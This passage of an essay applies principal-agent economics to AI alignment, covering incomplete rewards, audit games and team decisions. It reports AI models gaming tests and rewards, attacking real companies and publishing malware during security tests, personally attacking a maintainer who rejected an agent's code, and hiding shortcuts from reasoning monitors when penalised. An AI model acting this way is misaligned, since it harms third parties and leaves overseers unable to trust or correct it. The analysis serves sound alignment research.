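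Comparing agents is harder when the more capable one encounters different problems. Suppose a human trader makes 10 deals a day and earns 5 on each. An AI system makes 40 and, being slightly misaligned, earns only 3 on each. It still earns 120 a day, compared with the trader's 50. But if one of those 40 deals is a kind the trader could never have made, and that deal loses 100, the AI system's total drops to 17. The principal therefore has to estimate which problems the agent will encounter as well as how well it will handle them.

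Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides have consistent beliefs and maximize expected utility, and they concede that neural networks may do neither. They argue that their result on universal delegation is still informative, since trusting an opaque system should be harder than trusting a transparent and rational one. That argument seems right for the negative result, but it gives less support to the positive one, because a principal who can't describe the system's values or predict which problems it will face can't do the calculation that would justify delegating.

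### From delegation sets to software permissions

Software permissions are a practical form of delegation set. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes matching the scope of permissions to the task in networks of AI agents and people. An agent could have standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In areas such as healthcare, it would receive access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate.

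Under the proposal, an agent that delegates part of its task would have to pass on fewer permissions than it holds, a rule called privilege attenuation. For example, a coding agent that can edit a whole database might let its sub-agent read only a few rows, which would limit the damage if an attacker took over the sub-agent. The proposal also includes automatic "circuit breakers", which would cancel permissions along the whole chain if an agent's reputation fell suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious.

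Under "graduated authority", agents with little reputation would face spending caps and mandatory oversight, while trusted ones could work with minimal intervention. This resembles the rule that an agent gets more discretion when its interests are closer to the principal's, but reputation is an imperfect measure of interests. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. A misaligned agent could also behave well until it had enough authority to make misbehaviour worthwhile, as in the pooling example of the last section.

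In a long chain of delegation, the user cannot follow what distant sub-agents do. The proposed remedy is a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. A model has no assets to pay for damage, so in practice a company would have to accept the liability.

Existing tools don't yet support all of this. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*, the DeepMind paper finds that MCP, Anthropic's protocol for connecting models to tools, can only grant or refuse access. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes a way to add time limits, narrower scopes and chains of delegation to a company's existing access rules without rewriting them.

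Tomašev and colleagues want agents to get explicit confirmation before any irreversible action. But they warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without much thought. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, those people keep formal authority while the agent gains real authority. They may also take the blame for decisions they did not really control, a position known as a "moral crumple zone". To prevent this, the proposed system would let low-risk steps proceed and require a written justification from the human reviewer when uncertainty is high.

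Reviewers also need enough practice to recognize a bad proposal. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI system would otherwise do. Like Athey and colleagues' deliberately unreliable system, this sacrifices some performance to keep people involved, but it doesn't add errors to the AI system's work.

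## What goes wrong when only part of the task can be rewarded?

The earlier models judge an agent's work by a single result, such as whether a patch survives review. Most jobs have several parts, and the principal can often measure only some of them. For example, if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend less time on creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the principal can sometimes do best by weakening or dropping a reward, even if the measure behind it is perfectly accurate.

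### Two tasks and one measure

Suppose a company hires a provider to fix bugs in its software. The company can count the fixed bugs, but it can't measure how easy the code will be to maintain. The provider puts effort *t*₁ into fixing bugs and *t*₂ into keeping the code maintainable. This work is worth *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) to the company and costs the provider *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The company observes *t*₁ with noise of variance σ² and pays a fixed sum plus α for each unit it observes.

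*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of one more unit of each kind of work, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly those costs rise as the provider does more of each kind. *C*₁₂ measures how much an extra unit of one kind raises the cost of the other, so it is positive when the two compete for the provider's time.

The provider fixes bugs until *C*₁ = α and works on maintainability until *C*₂ = 0. The second condition assumes that the provider does some maintainability work without a bonus, in the way that many teachers would teach creative thinking without one. If the provider fixes one more bug, it cuts its maintainability work by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ to keep *C*₂ at zero, so the extra fix is worth only *B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ to the company.

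The fix costs the provider α in effort, which the company has to cover. A risk-averse provider also wants a premium of ½*r*σ²α², where *r* measures its dislike of risk. Raising α by one unit adds *r*σ²α to the premium and 1/(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂) units of bug fixing. The best incentive makes the value of the last fix equal to its full cost:

*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ = α + α*r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂).

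Solving for α gives

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

If the provider is risk-neutral, *r* is zero and the denominator is 1, but the numerator stays the same, so the company should still limit the incentive.

For example, let *B*₁ = 10, *C*₁₁ = *C*₂₂ = 1, *C*₁₂ = 0.5 and *r* = 0. Each extra unit of bug fixing then displaces half a unit of work on maintainability, so α = 10 − *B*₂/2. The best incentive is 10 if maintainability has no value, 6 if a unit of it is worth 8, and 0 if a unit is worth 20.

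If a unit is worth 8 and the company pays 10 instead of 6, it gets 5.3 more units of bug fixing and 2.7 fewer units of work on maintainability. This adds 32 to the value of the work but 42.7 to the provider's costs, so the company loses 10.7.

The result reverses if work on one task makes the other easier. For example, fixing bugs might teach the provider how the code works, which would help with maintenance. With *C*₁₂ = −0.5 and *B*₂ = 8, the best incentive is 14, which is more than a fixed bug is worth by itself.

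At the other extreme, the provider may care only about its total effort and not about how that effort is divided between tasks. With any bonus for fixing bugs, it then puts no effort into maintainability. Holmström and Milgrom use this case to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. Such a bonus would lead the builder to neglect courtesy and attention to detail. These bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

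### Protecting the part that nobody measures

Selling the project to a risk-neutral agent solved the basic hidden-action problem. It also works here if the agent then bears the consequences of the unmeasured work. Holmström and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. Strong sales incentives are less dangerous with franchisees because a franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its future value, whereas a manager with the same incentives could neglect it at the company's expense.

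A principal can also restrict the agent's other activities. A firm can let a salesperson on commission do more personal business during working hours than an official on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. These restrictions substitute for pay, much like the delegation sets in the last section.

Finally, the principal can put the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. The company might pay one provider per fixed bug and another a flat fee to maintain the code. But this helps only if work on one task doesn't affect the other, and a careless fix makes the code harder to maintain, whoever maintains it.

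### Rewards as incomplete contracts

A developer training an AI model also has to reward what it can score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such a reward to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what should happen in every circumstance. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. Similarly, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. The system learned to circle around targets that gave points and never finished the race.

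Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable. They match the reasons for them in the two fields as follows.

| Why contracts have gaps | The counterpart in AI rewards |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | The designer overlooks side effects |
| Careful drafting is expensive | Careful engineering is expensive |
| A court could not verify some of the facts | No known method can make a system learn some rewards |
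| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties leave gaps for a court to fill | The designer leaves gaps for a third party to fill |
| One side gains from a gap | The designer withholds information from the system, or the system acts to preserve its reward |

The last comparison is the loosest, because a model does not bargain over its reward. LaCroix points out the more basic difference that people have interests before anyone hires them, whereas the conflict with an AI system arises because its designer can't specify the objective completely.

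The cost *C* also has no exact counterpart in a model, which doesn't get tired. Tasks can still compete for a limited number of tokens, and the quickest way to a high score may damage something that the score leaves out. For example, a model may pass a test by deleting the feature that the test checks.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield interpret selling the firm as giving the agent the full objective, which designers can only approximate with broader rewards. In the two-task model, a broader reward adds a rough measure of *t*₂. For example, a social network could reward its news feed algorithm both for clicks and for whether people keep using the network, but people can keep using something that is bad for them.

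Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider a robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward covers only boxes. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. Lawyers would say the contract contains an implied term, an unwritten obligation that comes from law or custom. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed.

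A fixed penalty for breaking things would not reproduce this term. If the boxes contain medical equipment for dying patients, most people would accept a broken vase. If the patients believe the vase is sacred, people may object to breaking it after all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict which actions a community would condemn in a particular situation, and to count that condemnation against those actions.

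*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the analogy to language models. In its example, a model suggests a bar for the evening in a place where alcohol is prohibited. The user didn't mention the prohibition, but a local person would have taken it for granted.

### How bad can an incomplete objective get?

Holmström and Milgrom's agent neglects the unmeasured task until the benefits and costs balance. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent that optimizes an incomplete objective indefinitely. The principal wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The agent's objective includes only some of these attributes.

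They illustrate this with a recommendation system that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The principal's utility is the sum of these four values, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose ad revenue and engagement quality each start at 1, the other two each start at 7, none can fall below zero, and the designer rewards only the first two.

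| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Agent's objective | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for the principal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| No better than the start | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes the principal better off, so early results would suggest that the objective is good. The final loss is small here because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero.

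Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an objective that omits some of what matters can cause an arbitrarily large loss of utility. Their theorem requires that, for every utility level *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, if an objective rises continuously with some attributes and omits others, fully optimizing it eventually pushes utility to *u* or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without this condition, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete objective, which an agent can fully optimize while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

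The condition holds, for example, if all of the following are true:

- Utility and resource use are both sums over the separate attributes.
- Every attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit.
- The utility gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute grows, and eventually falls to zero.

The theorem doesn't establish how soon the harm begins, and real training runs end long before an agent has optimized its objective completely. It also assumes that more of any attribute always uses up resources, so it doesn't cover cases where an omitted attribute helps a rewarded one, as when a healthy community attracts advertisers. The theorem therefore gives reason to worry about prolonged optimization when goals compete, but it doesn't show that every incomplete reward is harmful.

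One remedy is to prevent the agent from changing the omitted attributes. Another is to revise the objective as circumstances change. In the example, the designer should reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent revisions improve the outcome as long as the agent wastes no resources and doesn't move too fast. However, the designer has to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those that were too hard to measure.

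An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that should receive a reward of *M* for reaching a goal, but also receives *M*/20 for being at an intermediate step. After reaching the goal, the agent receives little reward for a long time, so it can earn more on average by staying at the intermediate step forever.

### How often do models exploit the gap?

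*BAITBENCH* (2026) measures reward hacking by planting shortcuts to a high score in artificial machine learning tasks. It tested seven leading agents and classified 57.1% of their runs as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed the need for valid results reduced this share by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted results that they had recognized as invalid.

The researchers call their figure a lower bound on how often agents exploit available shortcuts. That claim seems too strong, because the benchmark uses only three kinds of shortcut, all in tasks with tabular data, and agents might exploit other kinds less often. The figure also doesn't show how often ordinary tasks contain a shortcut.

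Anthropic looked for related behaviour in the training of its own models, where nobody had planted shortcuts for this purpose. A classifier flagged episodes in which a model recognized a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. It flagged 3.4% of Claude Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it was doing. In another 16%, it gave the answer it expected the answer key to have instead of the one it thought correct.

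These rates are much lower than *BAITBENCH*'s, but they count only cases where the model wrote down its excuse. In the first excuse, the agent neglects a requirement because it doesn't affect the score, which closely matches the multitask model.

### Do the security-test incidents fit the pattern?

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a secret called a flag. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look and said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target.

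Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the incidents mainly to the configuration error and the models' false belief that the systems were part of the exercise. If these causes were the whole explanation, a model with a complete objective might have done the same. In the tests described earlier, however, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

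In September, Anthropic revised its explanation after testing whether evidence about the systems changed what the models did. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions. At one decision point, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% when the evidence was stronger, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

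False belief is therefore not enough to explain Mythos 5's behaviour. An incomplete contract explains part of it, since the instructions specified the flag but not the limits. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. In reruns, it continued to interact with the company's system 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was long established barely changed this rate, but a notice prohibiting access reduced it to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator to zero.

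The contract also had no clause for events that made the task impossible, like the hurricane in the pea contract. When one research model's target machine shut down automatically, the model attacked neighbouring machines. Researchers reran this moment and let the model give up without a penalty if it could justify doing so, and it always gave up within four turns.

Nobody was rewarding the AI models during these tests, though, so the multitask model could only explain how earlier training had made them reckless. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to escape from simulated test environments. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to hack rewards, and this version attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. But Anthropic found no definitive cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Milder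 forms of that reasoning should have become more common during training if the rewards were teaching it, and they did not.

Anthropic's own decisions fit the multitask pattern better. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was rewarded for accepting failure on impossible tasks. Employees easily noticed that the other version was much more usable, but the harm was hard to measure because that version's slightly worse alignment results were within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released the more usable version and now considers leaving out the training on impossible tasks a mistake.

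The two versions also differed in other ways, but a later experiment gives cleaner evidence. Anthropic gave the same partly trained model more training on boundaries, then scored the resulting model for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. It averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

### Haven't models learned the implied terms?

The box-carrying robot had no information about the value of vases. Current language models have learned from human writing that people mind when their property is broken, so the example may seem out of date.

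The incidents partly support this objection, because the models could state the terms they broke. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". When researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorized the attack and whether the authorization covered a real company, it always conceded that it had no permission. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted systems to predict what people would condemn and to give that prediction weight. These models could predict the condemnation but didn't reliably give it weight.

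More recent models have improved, though unevenly. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 took fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and was less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. In simulated coding tasks that were impossible to complete within the permitted environment, Mythos 5 tried to leave that environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

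The results are less clear in simulated versions of the flag test. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, but the older Opus 4.6 in only 21%. These rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two newest models also caused severe harm only in runs where their output described the environment as fake, which it was.

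In one case outside such tests, an AI agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. After a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind (Anthropic, 2026). Most people wouldn't need a written rule to know not to do this, though we can't tell from one case how common such behaviour is.

Even an explicit term can become less effective during a long task. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the named systems were in scope, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns had followed the reminder.

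People also break contract terms they know about. Holmström and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her geography classes the answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating. Human contracts can rely on implied terms partly because employers and courts punish people who break them. A model cannot lose its job or pay damages, so a principal has more reason to put important limits in writing, repeat them during long tasks and enforce them through permissions.

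## When is checking the agent's work worth the cost?

A written limit does little good if nobody checks whether the agent kept to it. In the billing example, the review used no resources, but a real one takes an engineer's time or a second model's tokens, so the principal must decide which work to check and how often.

Robert Townsend introduced costly verification to economics in 1979. In his model, an investor funds a project, and only the borrower sees what it earns unless the investor pays for an inspection. Suppose the project earns 20, 60 or 100 with equal probability, an inspection costs 6, and the investor needs to get back 40 on average. If the investor takes a share of the earnings, the borrower gains by understating them, so the investor has to inspect every report below 100, which costs 4 on average. If the borrower instead owes a fixed 53, the investor needs to inspect only when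 the borrower can't pay, and then takes everything the project earned. Inspections then cost 2 on average.

Inspecting at random is cheaper still. If a borrower caught lying loses everything, the lender needs to inspect only five out of six reports of 20. A borrower who earned 60 keeps 7 by paying the debt. Reporting 20 instead would let it keep 40 one time in six and nothing otherwise, an average of about 6.7. A firm that reimburses a provider's computing costs could similarly pay small bills without inspection and inspect some of the large ones at random.

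### Why a harsher penalty may not reduce cheating

Townsend's investor promises in advance when it will inspect, whereas the principal in an inspection game decides each time whether to check.

Suppose a firm gives tasks to a coding agent. We again treat the agent and its provider as one party. When the agent cuts a corner, it gains 2 if nobody notices and loses 8 if the firm catches it. A check costs the firm 1 and saves the firm 5 if it finds a fault.

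| | Firm checks | Firm doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works properly | Agent 0, firm −1 | Agent 0, firm 0 |
| Agent cuts a corner | Agent −8, firm −1 | Agent 2, firm −5 |

If the agent always worked properly, the firm would stop checking, and the agent would then start cutting corners. If the agent always cut corners, the firm would always check, and the agent would stop. So in equilibrium, both must be unpredictable. When the firm checks with probability *q*, cutting a corner earns the agent 2(1 − *q*) − 8*q* = 2 − 10*q* on average, which is zero at *q* = 0.2. When the agent cuts corners with probability *p*, a check saves the firm 5*p* on average, which equals the cost of checking at *p* = 0.2. The firm therefore checks 20% of the time, and the agent cuts corners 20% of the time.

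If the penalty rises from 8 to 18, cutting a corner earns 2 − 20*q*, so the firm needs to check only 10% of the time to keep the agent indifferent. The agent still cuts corners 20% of the time, because that rate depends only on what a check costs and saves the firm. With fewer checks, the share of tasks with an undetected fault rises from 16% to 18%. The firm loses an average of 1 per task under either penalty. A cheaper check would help more. If it cost 0.5, the agent would cut corners only 10% of the time.

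*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this "paradox of penalties" to articles by the political scientist George Tsebelis from 1989 and 1990. In the laboratory experiments it cites, people inspected less when the punishment was higher, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the punishment more than the theory predicts.

### Promising to check

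The paradox disappears if the firm can commit in advance to checking slightly more than 20% of tasks. At 21%, cutting a corner earns the agent 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 on average, so it always works properly. The firm then spends 0.21 per task on checks instead of losing 1. A harsher penalty now helps too, since a penalty of 18 lets the firm get the same result by checking 11% of tasks.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves more generally that higher penalties never hurt a principal that commits to an audit policy, because it can audit proportionally less without changing the agents' incentives. The paper also shows why the principal should audit slightly above the rate at which agents are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In one example, that rate is 25%. At exactly 25%, all the agents might lie, which would leave the principal with a utility of 0.25.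 Just above it, they all tell the truth and the principal gets almost 1.88.

The promise to check is hard to keep because once the agent works properly, every check is a waste of money, and a busy reviewer will be tempted to skip some. To keep the promise, an operator could have software select tasks at random and hold back their results until someone has checked them.

The principal can also hire a supervisor and reward it separately for checking, although the supervisor may then collude with the agent. Agarwal and colleagues point to the economist David Rahman's proposal for keeping the supervisor honest, which is to occasionally commit deliberate violations and see whether the supervisor reports them. This should be easy with an AI supervisor, provided it doesn't recognize the planted violations as tests.

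### Where to place the audits

Das and colleagues write about people who apply for benefits or credit, but their method also fits providers that describe their own work. Suppose a customer pays 10 for an easy job, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. Only the provider knows how hard a job was, unless the customer audits the claim. If the customer discovers a false claim, the provider loses 50.

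No provider gains by calling a hard job easy, so the customer should never audit claims of "easy". A provider gains 10 by calling an easy job medium, so the customer has to audit slightly more than 10/50 = 20% of "medium" claims. A provider gains 30 by calling an easy job hard, so the customer has to audit slightly more than 60% of "hard" claims. The audit rate for each claim depends on how much a provider would gain by making it falsely.

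The customer may do better by tolerating some lies. If it audits just over 40% of "hard" claims and no others, providers will call their easy jobs medium but report other jobs truthfully. This saves audits but costs the customer 10 for each easy job, so it is worthwhile if easy jobs are rare. However, a budget of no more than 400 audits per 1,000 jobs may deter nobody, because it is then an equilibrium for every provider to claim that its job was hard.

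These calculations assume that an audit never accuses an honest agent. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) allows for false accusations and finds that the best audit rate for society is the lowest one that deters cheating. It also finds that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks. So the result that higher penalties never hurt depends on how accurate the audits are.

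### Training a solver and an auditor together

Telling a trained model that it will be checked more often may not change its behaviour, but rewards and penalties during training do. Agarwal and colleagues use rewards and penalties to train two language models together, a solver that does a task and an auditor that checks the solver's work. They use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, so neither model has to reason about its rewards.

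In their basic model, the solver gains *g* from a misaligned answer, such as a persuasive guess. Its reward is lower by *D* when an audit exposes the answer. The auditor receives *v* for catching a misaligned answer, and pays *k* for each audit and a further *m* for each false alarm. In equilibrium,

share of aligned answers = (*v* − *k*)/(*v* + *m*) and audit rate = *g*/*D*.

The coding agent above corresponds to *g* = 2, *D* = 10, *v* = 5, *k* = 1 and *m* = 0, which again gives 80% and 20%. The new parameter, *m*, is the auditor's loss from a false alarm. Raising it from 0 to 1 makes the auditor more reluctant to check, and the share of misaligned answers rises from a fifth to a third.

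Training may never settle at this equilibrium. While the auditor is active, the solver learns to give aligned answers. Auditing is then rarely worthwhile, so the auditor learns to stop, and the solver can return to giving misaligned answers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the rewards during training to hold the pair near the principal's preferred outcome of aligned answers and few audits.

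The experiment tested this on programming problems with two copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one as the solver and one as the auditor. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then either wrote a single test meant to make the program fail, or declined. The principal valued a correct program at 1, an error that the auditor caught at 0.5, a refusal to answer at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and a missed error at −1.

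The training rewards were different from these values. A separate program chose them for each of 80 rounds from eight tables. For example, one table gave a solver a better reward for declining, and another penalised an auditor more for raising false alarms. The program favoured tables that had led to outcomes the principal valued, but it kept trying tables whose effects were still uncertain.

| Training method | Share of all held-out responses, refusals included, that were wrong programs |
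|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, adjusted rewards | 28.6% |

Adjusting the rewards cut wrong answers by 52% compared with the best alternative. Most of this improvement seems to come from the solver declining problems it would probably get wrong, rather than from better programming. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer every problem, 58% of its programs failed, close to the original error rate. On the problems it would have declined, 86% of its programs failed.

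Knowing when to decline is still valuable but easy to get wrong. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining did so 97.5% of the time.

The skill carried over only partly to LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming problems. The solver's share of wrong answers was 56.75%, compared with 84% for the models trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. But the solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall, and it did worse than the original model when scored by the principal's own values.

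The run with fixed default rewards failed. Partway through training, the auditor was declining to check 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the inspection game, in which an auditor has less reason to check as correct programs become more common. But about 60% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were still wrong programs at the end, so the auditor still had many errors to find. The auditor's rewards may explain the collapse at least as well. It lost 2 for an unusable test and earned only 1 for catching an error, so an auditor that often wrote unusable tests did best by not checking.

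It is also unclear how much the choice of rewards mattered. By the end, the program's value estimates for the eight tables ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, and it had used each table between eight and eleven times. Switching between the tables at random might have worked about as well, but none of the main comparisons tested this. Each method also had only one training run.

When no test can settle whether an answer is right, Agarwal and colleagues propose adding a judge, such as a person, to review every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest. If the auditor left errors unflagged, the sample would expose some of them and both models would lose reward. The principal could also use the sample to estimate how many errors the auditor misses. If the judge samples a tenth of the unflagged answers and finds eight errors, the estimate is about 80.

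### When the result can be checked completely

Checking the result can make the agent's conduct irrelevant. In a machine-checked proof, the prover writes every step in a formal language, and a fairly simple program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the checker is sound, a proof that passes establishes the theorem, whether the prover worked hard or guessed, and even if it is far more able than whoever asked for the proof. The check takes little enough computation to run on every proof, so no inspection game arises.

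One example is the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but it relied on long computer calculations, and the referees could not fully certify it. Hales then led the Flyspeck project, which completed a machine-checked proof in 2014.

A proof checker can't detect missing credit for earlier work. It also can't determine whether the formal statement means what the principal intended, so people still have to read the definitions. In software, this is the incomplete contract problem from the last section, since a program can provably meet a specification that omits something important. The check also covers only the finished proof, not what else the agent did with its computer access. If no proof arrives, the principal can't tell whether the problem was too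 hard or the agent gave up early.

### What happens when a penalty falls on the reasoning

The principal has to watch how the agent works to learn anything that checking the result leaves out. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and a checker can read it. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI study, found that reading this text can expose reward hacking far more effectively than looking at actions and outputs alone, even if the reader is a weaker model. The study also found that penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut can help if the training pressure is light.

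Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

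During training, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%. But features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the drop in discussion in the first run.

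The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Giving up a shortcut can lower the task score, but leaving out the mention does not, so training favoured leaving shortcuts unmentioned.

As a result, the signal became much less informative. Suppose a model takes a shortcut on 10% of tasks and never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. If it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, the chance that it took one when it mentions none in its reasoning is 0.0112/0.9112, or about 1.2%. If it leaves 36.4% unmentioned, the chance is about 3.9%.

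The informativeness principle recommends basing rewards on any signal that reveals something new about the agent's action, but it assumes that the action alone determines how likely each signal is. Here, the model can change what it writes without changing what it does, so its reasoning is more useful if the developer reads it but leaves it out of the reward. A developer who finds a shortcut in the reasoning can still fix the test that rewarded it. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

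Leaving a model's reasoning alone may not be enough to preserve it as evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

Suppose the firm in the inspection game checks the agent's work by reading its reasoning, so it misses every corner that the agent cuts silently. With Google's figures, such a check would find 89% of cut corners at the start of training and 64% at the end. The minimum share of tasks the firm would have to check to deter the agent would rise from 23% to 31%. If the firm couldn't commit to checking, the share of tasks on which the agent cuts corners would rise by the same amount, from 23% to 31%. Once a check finds fewer than one in five cut corners, it costs more than it saves, even if the agent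 cuts corners every time.

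## What should agents do when they share a goal but not their information?

The two coding agents in the first section, whose program crashed over a renamed database column, lacked a plan for who should do what and who should tell whom, so checks and bonuses would not have helped them. The theory of teams is meant to supply such a plan.

### One payoff, several decision rules

In Marschak and Radner's model, every member receives the same payoff, *u*(*a*, *x*), where *a* lists the members' actions and *x* is the state of the world. The information structure gives member *i* the observation *y*ᵢ = ηᵢ(*x*), and the decision rule δᵢ turns it into an action. The team chooses its rules in advance to maximize

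E[*u*(δ₁(*y*₁), …, δₙ(*y*ₙ), *x*)].

A rule covers everything a member might see, including things that never happen, because the other members plan around the whole rule.

A team can search for good rules by improving one member's rule at a time while keeping the others fixed. When no such change helps, the set of rules is person-by-person optimal, but it may still be far from the best. Suppose two coding agents each store dates in format A or format B. The team gets 10 if both use A, 6 if both use B, and 0 if the formats differ. If both use B, either agent would reduce the payoff from 6 to 0 by switching alone, so the pair is person-by-person optimal. A developer who starts there and tunes one agent's instructions while keeping the other's fixed would never find the better pair.

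In the 1962 version of *Team Decision Problems*, Radner gave conditions under which any person-by-person optimal set of rules is also the best for the team. Apart from some technical requirements, the conditions are that no member's action affects what another observes and that, for every state *x*, the payoff is concave and differentiable in all the actions together. Roughly, this second condition means that the payoff forms a smooth hill with no second peak.

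A climber on such a hill who can't get higher by walking north, south, east or west must be at the top. The date formats don't form a hill, because nothing lies between A and B. The hill also has to be smooth. *Deep Teams* (Arabneydi and Aghdam, 2019) gives an example in which two members each choose a number that is zero or more, and the team's loss is the larger of the two. If both choose 3, neither can reduce the loss alone, although there would be no loss if both chose zero. The payoff has only one peak, but a sharp ridge leads diagonally up to it, and a step off the ridge in either member's direction never goes up.

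### What is a message worth?

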